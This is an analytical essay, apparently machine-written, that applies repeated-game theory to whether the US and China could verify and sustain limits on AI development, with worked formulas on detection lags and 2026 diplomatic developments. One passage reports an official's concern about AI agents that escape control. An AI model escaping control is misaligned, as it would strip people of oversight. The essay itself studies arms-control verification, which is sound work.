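# Detecting defection: how far repeated-game cooperation can restrain US–China AI development

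## Tit-for-tat and the shadow of the future

Repeated-game theory studies how parties behave when they face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what the others did before. Political scientists used it during the Cold War to explain how rival states could keep to limits on weapons or tariffs without a world government to enforce them. The United States and China now face the same problem over artificial intelligence. Each might accept a limit on its own AI development if the other did too, but each has reason to fear that the other would secretly break the limit and pull ahead.

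Restraint here means keeping to such a limit, whether the two governments have signed it or only tacitly accept it. Defection means breaking it, openly or in secret. Game theorists can state exactly when self-interest alone will keep a rival restrained, but their condition applies only if each side can see what the other has done.

### One round of the game

The starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised around 1950. In the original story, two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other without knowing what the other will do. Two countries choosing between restraint and defection can be in the same position. The payoffs below, from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), are what one country gets from each combination of choices.

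| | The rival shows restraint | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | R = 3 (mutual restraint) | S = 0 (exploited) |
| **Defection** | T = 5 (defecting alone) | P = 1 (mutual defection) |

The country does better to defect whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival keeps to the limit, defection earns 5 and restraint earns 3. If the rival cheats, defection earns 1 and restraint earns 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when mutual restraint would have given each 3.

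A game is a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs rank T > R > P > S and R is larger than the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5). Without the second requirement, the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The ranking is an assumption about what governments want, and it may be false. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advised analysts who see two states in conflict to consider Deadlock first, where both states prefer racing to mutual restraint. Better monitoring would not help in that case because there would be no agreement to protect.

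A promise does not help in the single round either, since whoever made it still gains by breaking it. The prospect of meeting again can help, as long as neither player knows which meeting is the last. If both know that round ten ends the game, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round ten. Each can foresee that, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this objection mattered little for states, because governments generally do not know when the last round will come.

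### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held a competition to find out how best to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He first reported on it in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would choose whether to cooperate or defect on each move, given the history of the game so far. He received fourteen entries from five disciplines and added a program that chose at random. Each program played a 200-move game against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each game, two players would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected.

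Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won the first round with an average score of 504. His program, tit-for-tat, was the simplest entered. It cooperated on the first move, then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated his analysis and ran a second round, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Anyone could submit tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did, and he won again. In the second round, each move had about a 0.35 per cent chance of ending the game, so nobody could plan a betrayal for the final move.

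Axelrod credited the result to four properties. Tit-for-tat is "nice", his word for never being the first to defect. In the first round the eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Tit-for-tat also retaliates at once. A softer version that punishes only two defections in a row would have won the first round if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth, partly because a program called TESTER defected on every other move against any opponent that did not retaliate.

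The third property is forgiveness. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection once, then cooperates again as soon as the other side does. Even this much forgiveness was barely enough. A program called JOSS played like tit-for-tat but defected unprovoked a tenth of the time. In their game, JOSS cheated on the sixth move, and the two fell into alternating retaliation. JOSS cheated again on the twenty-fifth, and from then on both defected on every move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, where steady cooperation would have brought each of them 600. The last property is clarity. Opponents could quickly work out how tit-for-tat played and that they would not gain by cheating it.

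Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent it played. It never defects first, so the best it can do in a single match is draw. Axelrod's first piece of advice to players was not to be envious. A draw suits a player who wants a high total score, but a government that judges itself by its lead over one rival may find it harder to accept.

The tournaments offer two states less guidance than their fame suggests. Axelrod himself identified three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first round, and he proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. A different field of entrants, scoring rule or set of payoffs can change the ranking. A tournament score is also an average over dozens of opponents, whereas Washington and Beijing would each be playing against one. The reasoning about incentives, which does not depend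 on tournament results, carries over best.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because players value later rewards less and because the relationship may end before those rewards arrive. One point in every round, forever, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, that is 10 points.

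Now give the rival the harshest possible rule, permanent punishment: show restraint until the other side defects once, then defect in every round afterwards. A country that keeps to the limit gets R in each round, worth R/(1 − δ) in all. A country that breaks it gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

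**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The defector gains 2 points now (5 in place of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 in place of 3). At δ = 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points now, which equals the gain. A player who values the future more than this does better by cooperating. This influence of later rounds on present choices is called the shadow of the future. If P, the payoff for mutual defection, were 2 instead of 1, the defector would lose only 1 point in each later round, and δ would have to reach 0.67 to sustain cooperation.

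Tit-for-tat requires a longer shadow of the future than permanent punishment does, because it forgives. A rival can defect, cooperate in the next round while taking its punishment, and then defect again once tit-for-tat has returned to cooperation. Repeating this cycle earns the rival 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a present value of 5/(1 − δ²).

| δ | Restraint in every round | Defection in every round | Defection every other round, against tit-for-tat |
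|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.67 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Axelrod gives the same two thresholds. Against tit-for-tat, defecting on alternate moves beats steady cooperation when δ is below two-thirds, and constant defection also beats it when δ is below one-half. So at δ = 0.6, of the two rules, only permanent punishment deters defection. But under permanent punishment, one mistake ends cooperation for good. James Friedman entered this rule in the first tournament, where it came seventh of the eight nice programs.

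### What the folk theorem leaves open

Permanent punishment and tit-for-tat are two of countless possible rules, and the folk theorem gives the general result. Under this theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain, in equilibrium, any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its strategy alone. A player in the standard game can guarantee itself at least 1 point per round by defecting, so patient players can sustain 3 points each.

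Patient players could also sustain many other outcomes. Suppose both sides show restraint in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth, one side defects while the other tolerates it. Their average payoffs are 3.5 and 2.25. Both are above 1, so the players could settle on this pattern too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an even split instead.

Axelrod proved that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. Against a rival who will defect whatever happens, restraint earns 0 instead of 1 and brings no later benefit. He also showed that in a large population at δ = 0.9, a small group of tit-for-tat players can prosper among constant defectors if as few as about one in twenty of their encounters are with one another. Two governments have no such group to join, so one of them has to try restraint first and see how the other responds. With these payoffs, a tit-for-tat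 player who meets a constant defector ends up with 9 points, against 10 for defecting from the start. The loss is only one point because the player discovers the betrayal after a single round.

### Seeing the other side's move

All of the calculations so far assume that the rival discovers the defection. In the derivation, the defector collects T exactly once because the rival sees the defection before choosing its own next move. Tit-for-tat needs the same assumption, since a player cannot copy a move it has not seen. The programs in the tournaments had the full and accurate history of play. Axelrod knew that real players may miss a defection or mistake cooperation for one. He thought somewhat imperfect monitoring could still be good enough, and tit-for-tat still came first when he reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent rate of misperception.

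His best-known historical case easily meets the premise. On the Western Front in the First World War, units that faced each other for long periods often refrained from shooting to kill if the other side did the same. A British officer taking over a French sector learned that the French fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. These men were enemies and were disobeying their own commanders, but they could hear at once when the other side broke the arrangement.

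A "round" is the time it takes the victim to discover a defection and respond. Axelrod applied this to arms control, where faster detection shortens the round and so raises δ. If a government values a payoff a year away at 0.81 of one today, its δ is 0.9 when violations come to light in six months and 0.81 when they take a full year. He concluded that an arms agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate so far that retaliation no longer removes the incentive to cheat. In 1984 he used the Soviet Union as his example of a state probing the limits of its agreements, and in a later short version of *The Evolution of Cooperation* he changed the example to both superpowers.

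*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines why states that want only to be safe so often alarm one another. Jervis argues that much depends on what happens to a state when the other side cheats. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and need not defect out of fear. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis describes two ways to gain time: inspection, which gives warning, and splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking more. He notes, however, that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee what the other side will want later.

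Oye argued more directly that reciprocity works only if states can reliably tell cooperation from defection and are able to answer in kind. Governments may disagree about what counts as a violation, as Washington and Moscow did over détente. They may fail to detect a violation, in which case the threat of reprisal loses its force. Or they may detect it but be unable to respond because their own bureaucracies and arms suppliers will not let them change course. For the first two problems, Oye proposed clearer rules and provisions for surveillance. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) added that the success of reciprocity depends partly on the institutions within which states negotiate. Perceptions also matter, because a government retaliates against the move it believes the other side made; Axelrod and Keohane called them "always significant and often decisive".

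Cooperation can survive even when players observe each other imperfectly, and game theorists have since proved versions of the folk theorem for this case. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, applied them to companies that promise to tell one another about security breaches but are tempted to keep quiet. In their model, sufficiently patient companies can sustain honest disclosure only if they have either a rating system whose imperfect results everyone sees or a channel for reporting what each of them suspects.

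Rivals in AI development may not observe each other's moves promptly or accurately. One side could learn of a defection a year late, never learn of it, or retaliate against one that never happened. The condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) was derived for players who see every move in time, so it may not hold for these rivals.

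## What restraint and defection would mean between Washington and Beijing

A government can catch its rival defecting only if both understand what counts as defection. Axelrod's tournaments did not have this problem because every program chose between the same two moves. Washington and Beijing would first have to write a rule, and the rule they chose would largely determine how much each could see of the other's conduct.

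### Five rules they could adopt

| Rule | What would break it | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Training a model meant to surpass the best existing ones | Physical: it takes many chips and a lot of electricity |
| Compute ceiling, say 10^26 operations per model | Continuing a training run past the ceiling | Physical in its inputs, digital in the count |
| Testing before release | Releasing a model without the agreed tests, or after rigged ones | A public release, but a digital omission |
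| Limit on AI automating AI research | Handing AI systems more of the research than the rule allows | Digital, and partly a matter of intent |
| Notification of serious incidents | Staying silent or reporting late | An omission, which depends on what the government knew |

A pause on frontier training is the easiest rule to announce, but "frontier" and "training" both need definitions. Developers keep improving finished models with further rounds of training, and they can get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer. A country could start no new training runs and still field more capable systems every few months. Unless the rule covered such cases, each side could in good faith accuse the other of breaking it.

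A compute ceiling replaces that judgement with a number, but nobody outside the data centre can see how much compute a developer has used. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 operations and a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that speed. The chips would reach the ceiling in about 29 days. The developer could use twice the permitted amount by running them for another 29 days, in the same building and on the same power supply. It could also train two models just under the ceiling and use one to teach the other, so the rule would have to state which operations count towards which model.

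Under a testing rule, everyone can see when a model is released, but the records showing whether the developer ran the agreed tests, and ran them honestly, are on its own computers. The rule also does not restrict development, so a laboratory could train as powerful a model as it liked and use it in-house without releasing it.

A limit on automated research would come closest to the process that worries many researchers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name automated research as one way AI capabilities could advance very suddenly, with each system helping to build a better one. But an AI agent edits code the same way for a shopping site as for the next model's training run, so an inspector would have to know what the work was for. The two governments would also have to agree on how to measure automation, because the share of code that AI writes and the number of decisions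 it makes without a human could give very different results.

A government breaks a notification rule only if it knows about a serious incident and keeps quiet. From abroad, a ministry that hides an accident looks the same as one that never learned of it because domestic companies didn't report it.

The pause and the ceiling would restrict development directly, and breaking either would leave physical traces. The limit on automated research might slow progress just as much, but a developer could break it without adding any chips.

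### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

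Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced the main commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. Each government announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), while Beijing used AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing expected it "in November".

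Neither statement defined "incident". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which events would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, added that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious.

The same commentary links the channel to a near miss that CNN reported shortly before the September talks. In the spring, American military analysts using an AI chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped the operation. Neither government has publicly connected the channel to the incident. A hotline could keep such a mistake from turning into a war, but it would not slow AI development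 in either country.

Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted something firmer from the November round. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, drew on conversations with people close to the talks for its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article proposed common grades of risk and a reporting procedure specifying which incidents to report, how soon, and the consequences of failing to report. Under such terms, failing to report a covered incident would be a recognisable breach.

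Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also confirmed the plan to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as involving no commitment to slow AI development.

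Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", IANS reported in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on AI safety, but this claim rests on a single news aggregator and deserves little weight.

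The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the understanding once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. A drone that picks and attacks a single target without human approval would break the first version but might not break the second. The other side also could not easily tell from the attack whether a person had approved it.

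It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and the leaders evidently discussed AI there. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for November. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By 5 December neither government appeared to have publicised a separate session or any result from one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

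The governments have taken up two of the five candidate rules, both in weak form. They plan to compare testing methods, but neither has promised to test anything. They have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but have not published any requirement to use it. The military understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit what companies build. Either country could begin the largest training run in history without breaking an agreement with the other.

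Some restraint exists outside these agreements. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing AI development at their companies, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Those were company decisions, and a Chinese developer that carried on at full speed would have broken no understanding. American export controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but Washington imposes them alone, so a Chinese company that evades them violates American law without breaking a bargain between the two governments. The Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and the dispute over them remained unresolved afterwards, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

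So neither side yet has anything to defect from in AI development itself. The incident channel could still be the kind of small first step Jervis recommended, if the two sides decide what they must report.

### Which game they are playing

Whether a stronger rule could hold depends on what each government wants. The prisoner's dilemma is only one possibility.

| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Best answer to restraint | Best answer to defection | What monitoring can do |
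|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Deter cheating |
| Trust dilemma | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Defect | Reassure each side about the other |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Nothing, as neither wants the limit |

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that the others will.

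Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, is this kind of game. They start with what advocates of racing already believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a rival that saw the project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to keep it. Even if they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint to winning.

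*The Manhattan Trap* uses illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Its table matches its text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Let q be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint then earns 10q on average and defection earns 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better once q exceeds one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still work. Cheating is already unprofitable against a rival who keeps to the limit, so verification does not have to make it so.

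Another of their examples shows how much Washington's choice still depends on its rival. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it will go ahead despite its fear of the technology.

The argument applies only to governments that share its premises. A government that expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains, rather than sudden dominance for whoever comes first, has less reason to prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

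Deadlock is the standard game with two payoffs swapped, so that mutual defection yields 3 and mutual restraint yields 1. Deterrence then requires a discount factor δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 1)/(5 − 3) = 2, but no discount factor can exceed 1. If either government has these preferences, a deal on mutual restraint is impossible. That government may still want other rules. For example, Washington could reject any ceiling on training and still sincerely want to be told about a runaway Chinese AI agent.

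### How fear of the technology changes the payoffs

How a government ranks the outcomes depends partly on how dangerous it believes AI to be. Suppose that, under the standard payoffs, any advance also carries a probability p of a catastrophe worth −20 to each country. For now, p is assumed to be the same whether one country advances or both do. A country that defects alone gets 5 if there is no catastrophe and −20 if there is, for an average of 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. Mutual restraint still gives each country 3, so defecting alone is worse than mutual restraint once p exceeds 8 per cent.

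| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Defecting alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Mutual defection (P) | Restraint while the rival defects (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 4.5 | 3 | 0.58 | −0.4 |
| 8% | 3 | 3 | −0.68 | −1.6 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 3 | −2.15 | −3 |

When p is above 8 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Neither country gains by cheating a rival who keeps to the limit, so each monitors the other more to reassure itself that its rival is still holding back than to deter cheating. At p = 15 per cent, a country should keep to the limit if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. At p = 10 per cent, it needs to be about 64 per cent sure.

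Countries that fear a catastrophe may still race. If the rival defects, a country that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe but gets none of the benefits, so it does better to race as well. This changes if each country's programme carries its own separate risk, because a second racer then adds to the danger. On that assumption, once p passes 8 per cent, each country does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so neither needs to monitor the other.

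A government that believes p is 2 per cent is still tempted to defect, because defecting alone is worth 4.5 to it and mutual restraint is worth 3. But its fear makes it easier to deter. If these payoffs recur in every round, the discount factor needed to keep it from defecting falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Deterrence works only if the other side can detect the defection.

The loss of 20 points is arbitrary, and a larger one would lower the threshold. If the catastrophe were worth −100, the temptation would disappear at about 1.9 per cent, and the same government would narrowly prefer restraint. Two governments that agree on the odds of disaster could still behave differently if they disagree about how bad it would be.

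Suppose instead that the two governments disagree about the odds, one putting them at 15 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The more worried government would gladly keep to a limit that both observed. But it knows that its rival considers a race fairly safe and is therefore tempted to cheat. If it expects cheating, its best reply is to race, even though it considers the race extremely dangerous, because racing gives it a payoff of −2.15 and keeping to the limit alone gives it −3.

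Two governments can race even when both are frightened. If both put p at 15 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 2 per cent, each expects the other to cheat and so moves first. Fear can replace observation only if both governments feel it and each knows that the other does.

### What each government says it believes

In Washington in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control", ABC News reported. Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins". According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Bessent takes the danger more seriously. Before the September summit he hoped to agree with Beijing on the main risks, including AI agents that escape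 control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But he also told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Taken at face value, Trump's statements suggest a government strongly tempted to race, or one that would rather race than accept any limit. Xi's statements could come from a government that truly fears losing control, but they are also compatible with racing. At the Shenzhen summit, he urged countries to adopt AI more widely and called it an engine of growth. Neither leader has given a numerical estimate of the risk.

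ABC News reported that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. That is about 1 per cent a round if spread evenly over ten yearly rounds, well below the 8 per cent in the example. A government that accepted the estimate would still be tempted to defect unless it valued extinction at about −190 or worse. Many people would value it that low, but there is no public evidence that either government has weighed the question this way.

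Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government believes. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent gains most when its rival holds back, so it has an incentive to sound as worried as one that puts the risk at 15 per cent.

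Private talks may reveal more. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing may disclose less for that reason. For now, neither government has good reason to think the other is too frightened to race, and each still has to watch what the other does.

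## How quickly and how surely defection must be detected

A government watching its rival may learn of a defection late or never. Deterrence can survive a good deal of both delay and missed detection, and small changes to the basic condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), show how much. In the examples below, a round is one month and δ is 0.95, so a government values a payoff a year away at 54 per cent of the same payoff today. Discovery brings permanent punishment unless an example specifies something milder.

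### Certain but late detection

Suppose the victim always finds out, but takes L months to do so and respond. The defector collects T in each of those L months and P in every month afterwards. It has no reason to stop early, because stopping would not prevent the discovery. Restraint is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^L(T − P), and so

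**δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

When L is 1, this is the basic condition. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reached a condition of the same form for two states that can break an agreement at any moment. He noted that if they could detect and answer a violation instantly, neither would gain by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem.

With the standard payoffs, δ^L must be at least 0.5. Since 0.95^13 is 0.51 and 0.95^14 is 0.49, the victim can take up to 13 months. If T rises from 5 to 15, δ^L must be at least 0.857, and the limit drops to three months. (At T = 15, the game is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because two countries that took turns exploiting each other would average 7.5. Governments are unlikely to take turns leading in AI, and the sum that a would-be defector does is the same either way.)

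Tit-for-tat allows less time. A country that defects for a single month gains 2 points now and loses 3 when the other side copies the move L months later. The later loss deters defection only if δ^L is at least two-thirds, which means a lag of no more than seven months. At T = 15, tit-for-tat fails however quickly the other side responds, because the country gains 12 points by defecting and loses only 3 in the month of punishment.

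Cooperation survives late detection more easily in three-player games. In an example from Kinateder (2009), *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, the required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.41 if two of the players see each other's moves one round late. In his version of the dilemma, the required δ never exceeds 0.5, however long the delay, provided that some player sees each defection at once and starts punishing it. A third country could do this for an AI agreement only if its own response hurt the defector.

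Laboratory evidence supports the link between speed and cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students anonymously for 60-second games. When players could switch moves at any time and see the other's move immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most versions of the game. It was less than half that when they could respond only eight times a minute, and close to zero when they chose once. In further sessions with two to 60 rounds a minute, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds got shorter. Everyone knew when the minute would end, so the textbook prediction was defection throughout.

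The result is good evidence about reaction time but poor evidence about secret state programmes, because the subjects were students who earned about $17.50 each and eventually saw every move accurately. Friedman and Oprea also mention US airlines, which in the early 1990s gained a computer system for monitoring and matching one another's fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for the airlines to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

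### Detection that may never come

Now suppose that the victim responds at once to anything it sees, but has only a probability q of seeing each month's defection. A month of defection gains T − R. With probability q it also costs R − P in every later month, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Defection does not pay when the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

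Rearranging for q gives

**q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).**

A country that defects for a month without being detected faces the same choice the next month, so if defecting for one month brings no net gain, defecting for longer doesn't either.

For the standard payoffs, the threshold is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 per cent a month. At that rate a defector has a 52 per cent chance of going undetected for a year, and goes undetected for 19 months on average, yet it does no better than a country that kept to the limit. The average is longer than the 13 months a fixed lag allows because the defector also risks being detected in the first few months, which count most towards its payoff. If T is 15, the threshold is about 32 per cent a month, and the defector has a 1 per cent chance of going undetected for a year.

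Sports authorities already depend on this sort of deterrence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) cites the Athlete Biological Passport, under which testers track an athlete's biological readings over time and authorities impose sanctions once the accumulated evidence makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. The paper proves that patient players can sustain cooperation with a rule of this kind. In one version of its model, the expected time to detection depends on how far the defector strays from the agreed conduct, so a cautious defector might accept a smaller gain to go undetected for longer.

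The formula treats every month as an independent chance of discovery. This overstates the monitor's chances, because a hidden data centre that escapes notice one month will probably escape it the next. In the extreme case, a site is either perfectly concealed or discovered in its first month, and the defector cannot tell beforehand which it will be. Deterrence then works only if the chance of perfect concealment is below 47 per cent under the standard payoffs, or below 10 per cent at T = 15. An intelligence agency that catches most violations quickly could therefore deter defection under the standard payoffs but fail to do so at T = 15.

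Lateness and uncertainty also compound. Suppose that after spotting something suspicious, the victim needs another m months to analyse it and agree on a response. The defector may already have given itself away without knowing it, which makes it more willing to carry on. The requirement becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ[δ^m(T − P) − (T − R)]).

| Extra months before the response (m) | Monthly chance of detection needed, T = 5 | Monthly chance of detection needed, T = 15 |
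|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 | 6% | 49% |
| 2 | 7% | 99% |
| 6 | 11% | Deterrence fails |
| 12 | 65% | Deterrence fails |

So when a single defection wins little, the two governments could tolerate slow and unreliable monitoring. A rival can deter defection even if it has only a one-in-nine chance each month of noticing a violation and then argues about it for half a year. If defection won three times as much, the rival would have no time for that argument if it were still to deter defection.

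That is a problem because waiting can be useful. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) showed that patient players can sustain cooperation even when news of each other's moves arrives after random delays, or sometimes not at all, if they wait before reacting to it. Waiting also gives a government time to find out whether the alarm was false. With T at 15, it can spend at most about two months checking.

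### Whether the punishment would happen

Under permanent punishment, the punisher and the defector each lose 2 points a month, so both would gain by returning to cooperation. A defector that expects this to happen is harder to deter. If it expects punishment to last only a year, the monthly chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 5 to 11 per cent under the standard payoffs, and from 32 to 69 per cent at T = 15.

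The punishment must also hurt the defector. If one country is well behind in AI, its threat to resume racing may not worry the leader much. If mutual defection gives the leader 2 points a month instead of 1, the other country needs an 11 per cent monthly chance of detecting the leader's defection, twice the standard figure. Fearon found that between equally powerful states, balanced agreements are the easiest to enforce, because in an unbalanced agreement the side with the worse terms is more tempted to defect. The temptation is smaller for a state that would suffer badly without any agreement.

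### Elections, succession and fear of war

Any chance that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons lowers δ. Suppose a government would weight next month's payoffs at 0.99 if it were sure the agreement would survive. A 4 per cent monthly chance of collapse lowers δ to 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95.

| Monthly chance of collapse | δ | Longest tolerable lag (T = 5 / T = 15) | Monthly chance of detection needed (T = 5 / T = 15) |
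|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 34 months / 7 months | 2% / 12% |
| 4% | 0.95 | 13 months / 3 months | 5% / 32% |
| 9% | 0.90 | 6 months / 1 month | 11% / 67% |

Washington and Beijing may not belong in the same row. If one has a δ of 0.98 and the other 0.90, the patient government has to watch its rival far more closely than the rival has to watch it. Neither can observe the other's δ, so each would be wise to build its monitoring for a less patient rival than it expects.

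Countries also outlast their leaders. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, modelled a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries whose policymakers serve limited but renewable terms. In their model, the wish for re-election made cooperation easier to sustain than if policymakers stayed in office for ever. An earlier version, *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, found that full cooperation was sustainable only if policymakers could be re-elected.

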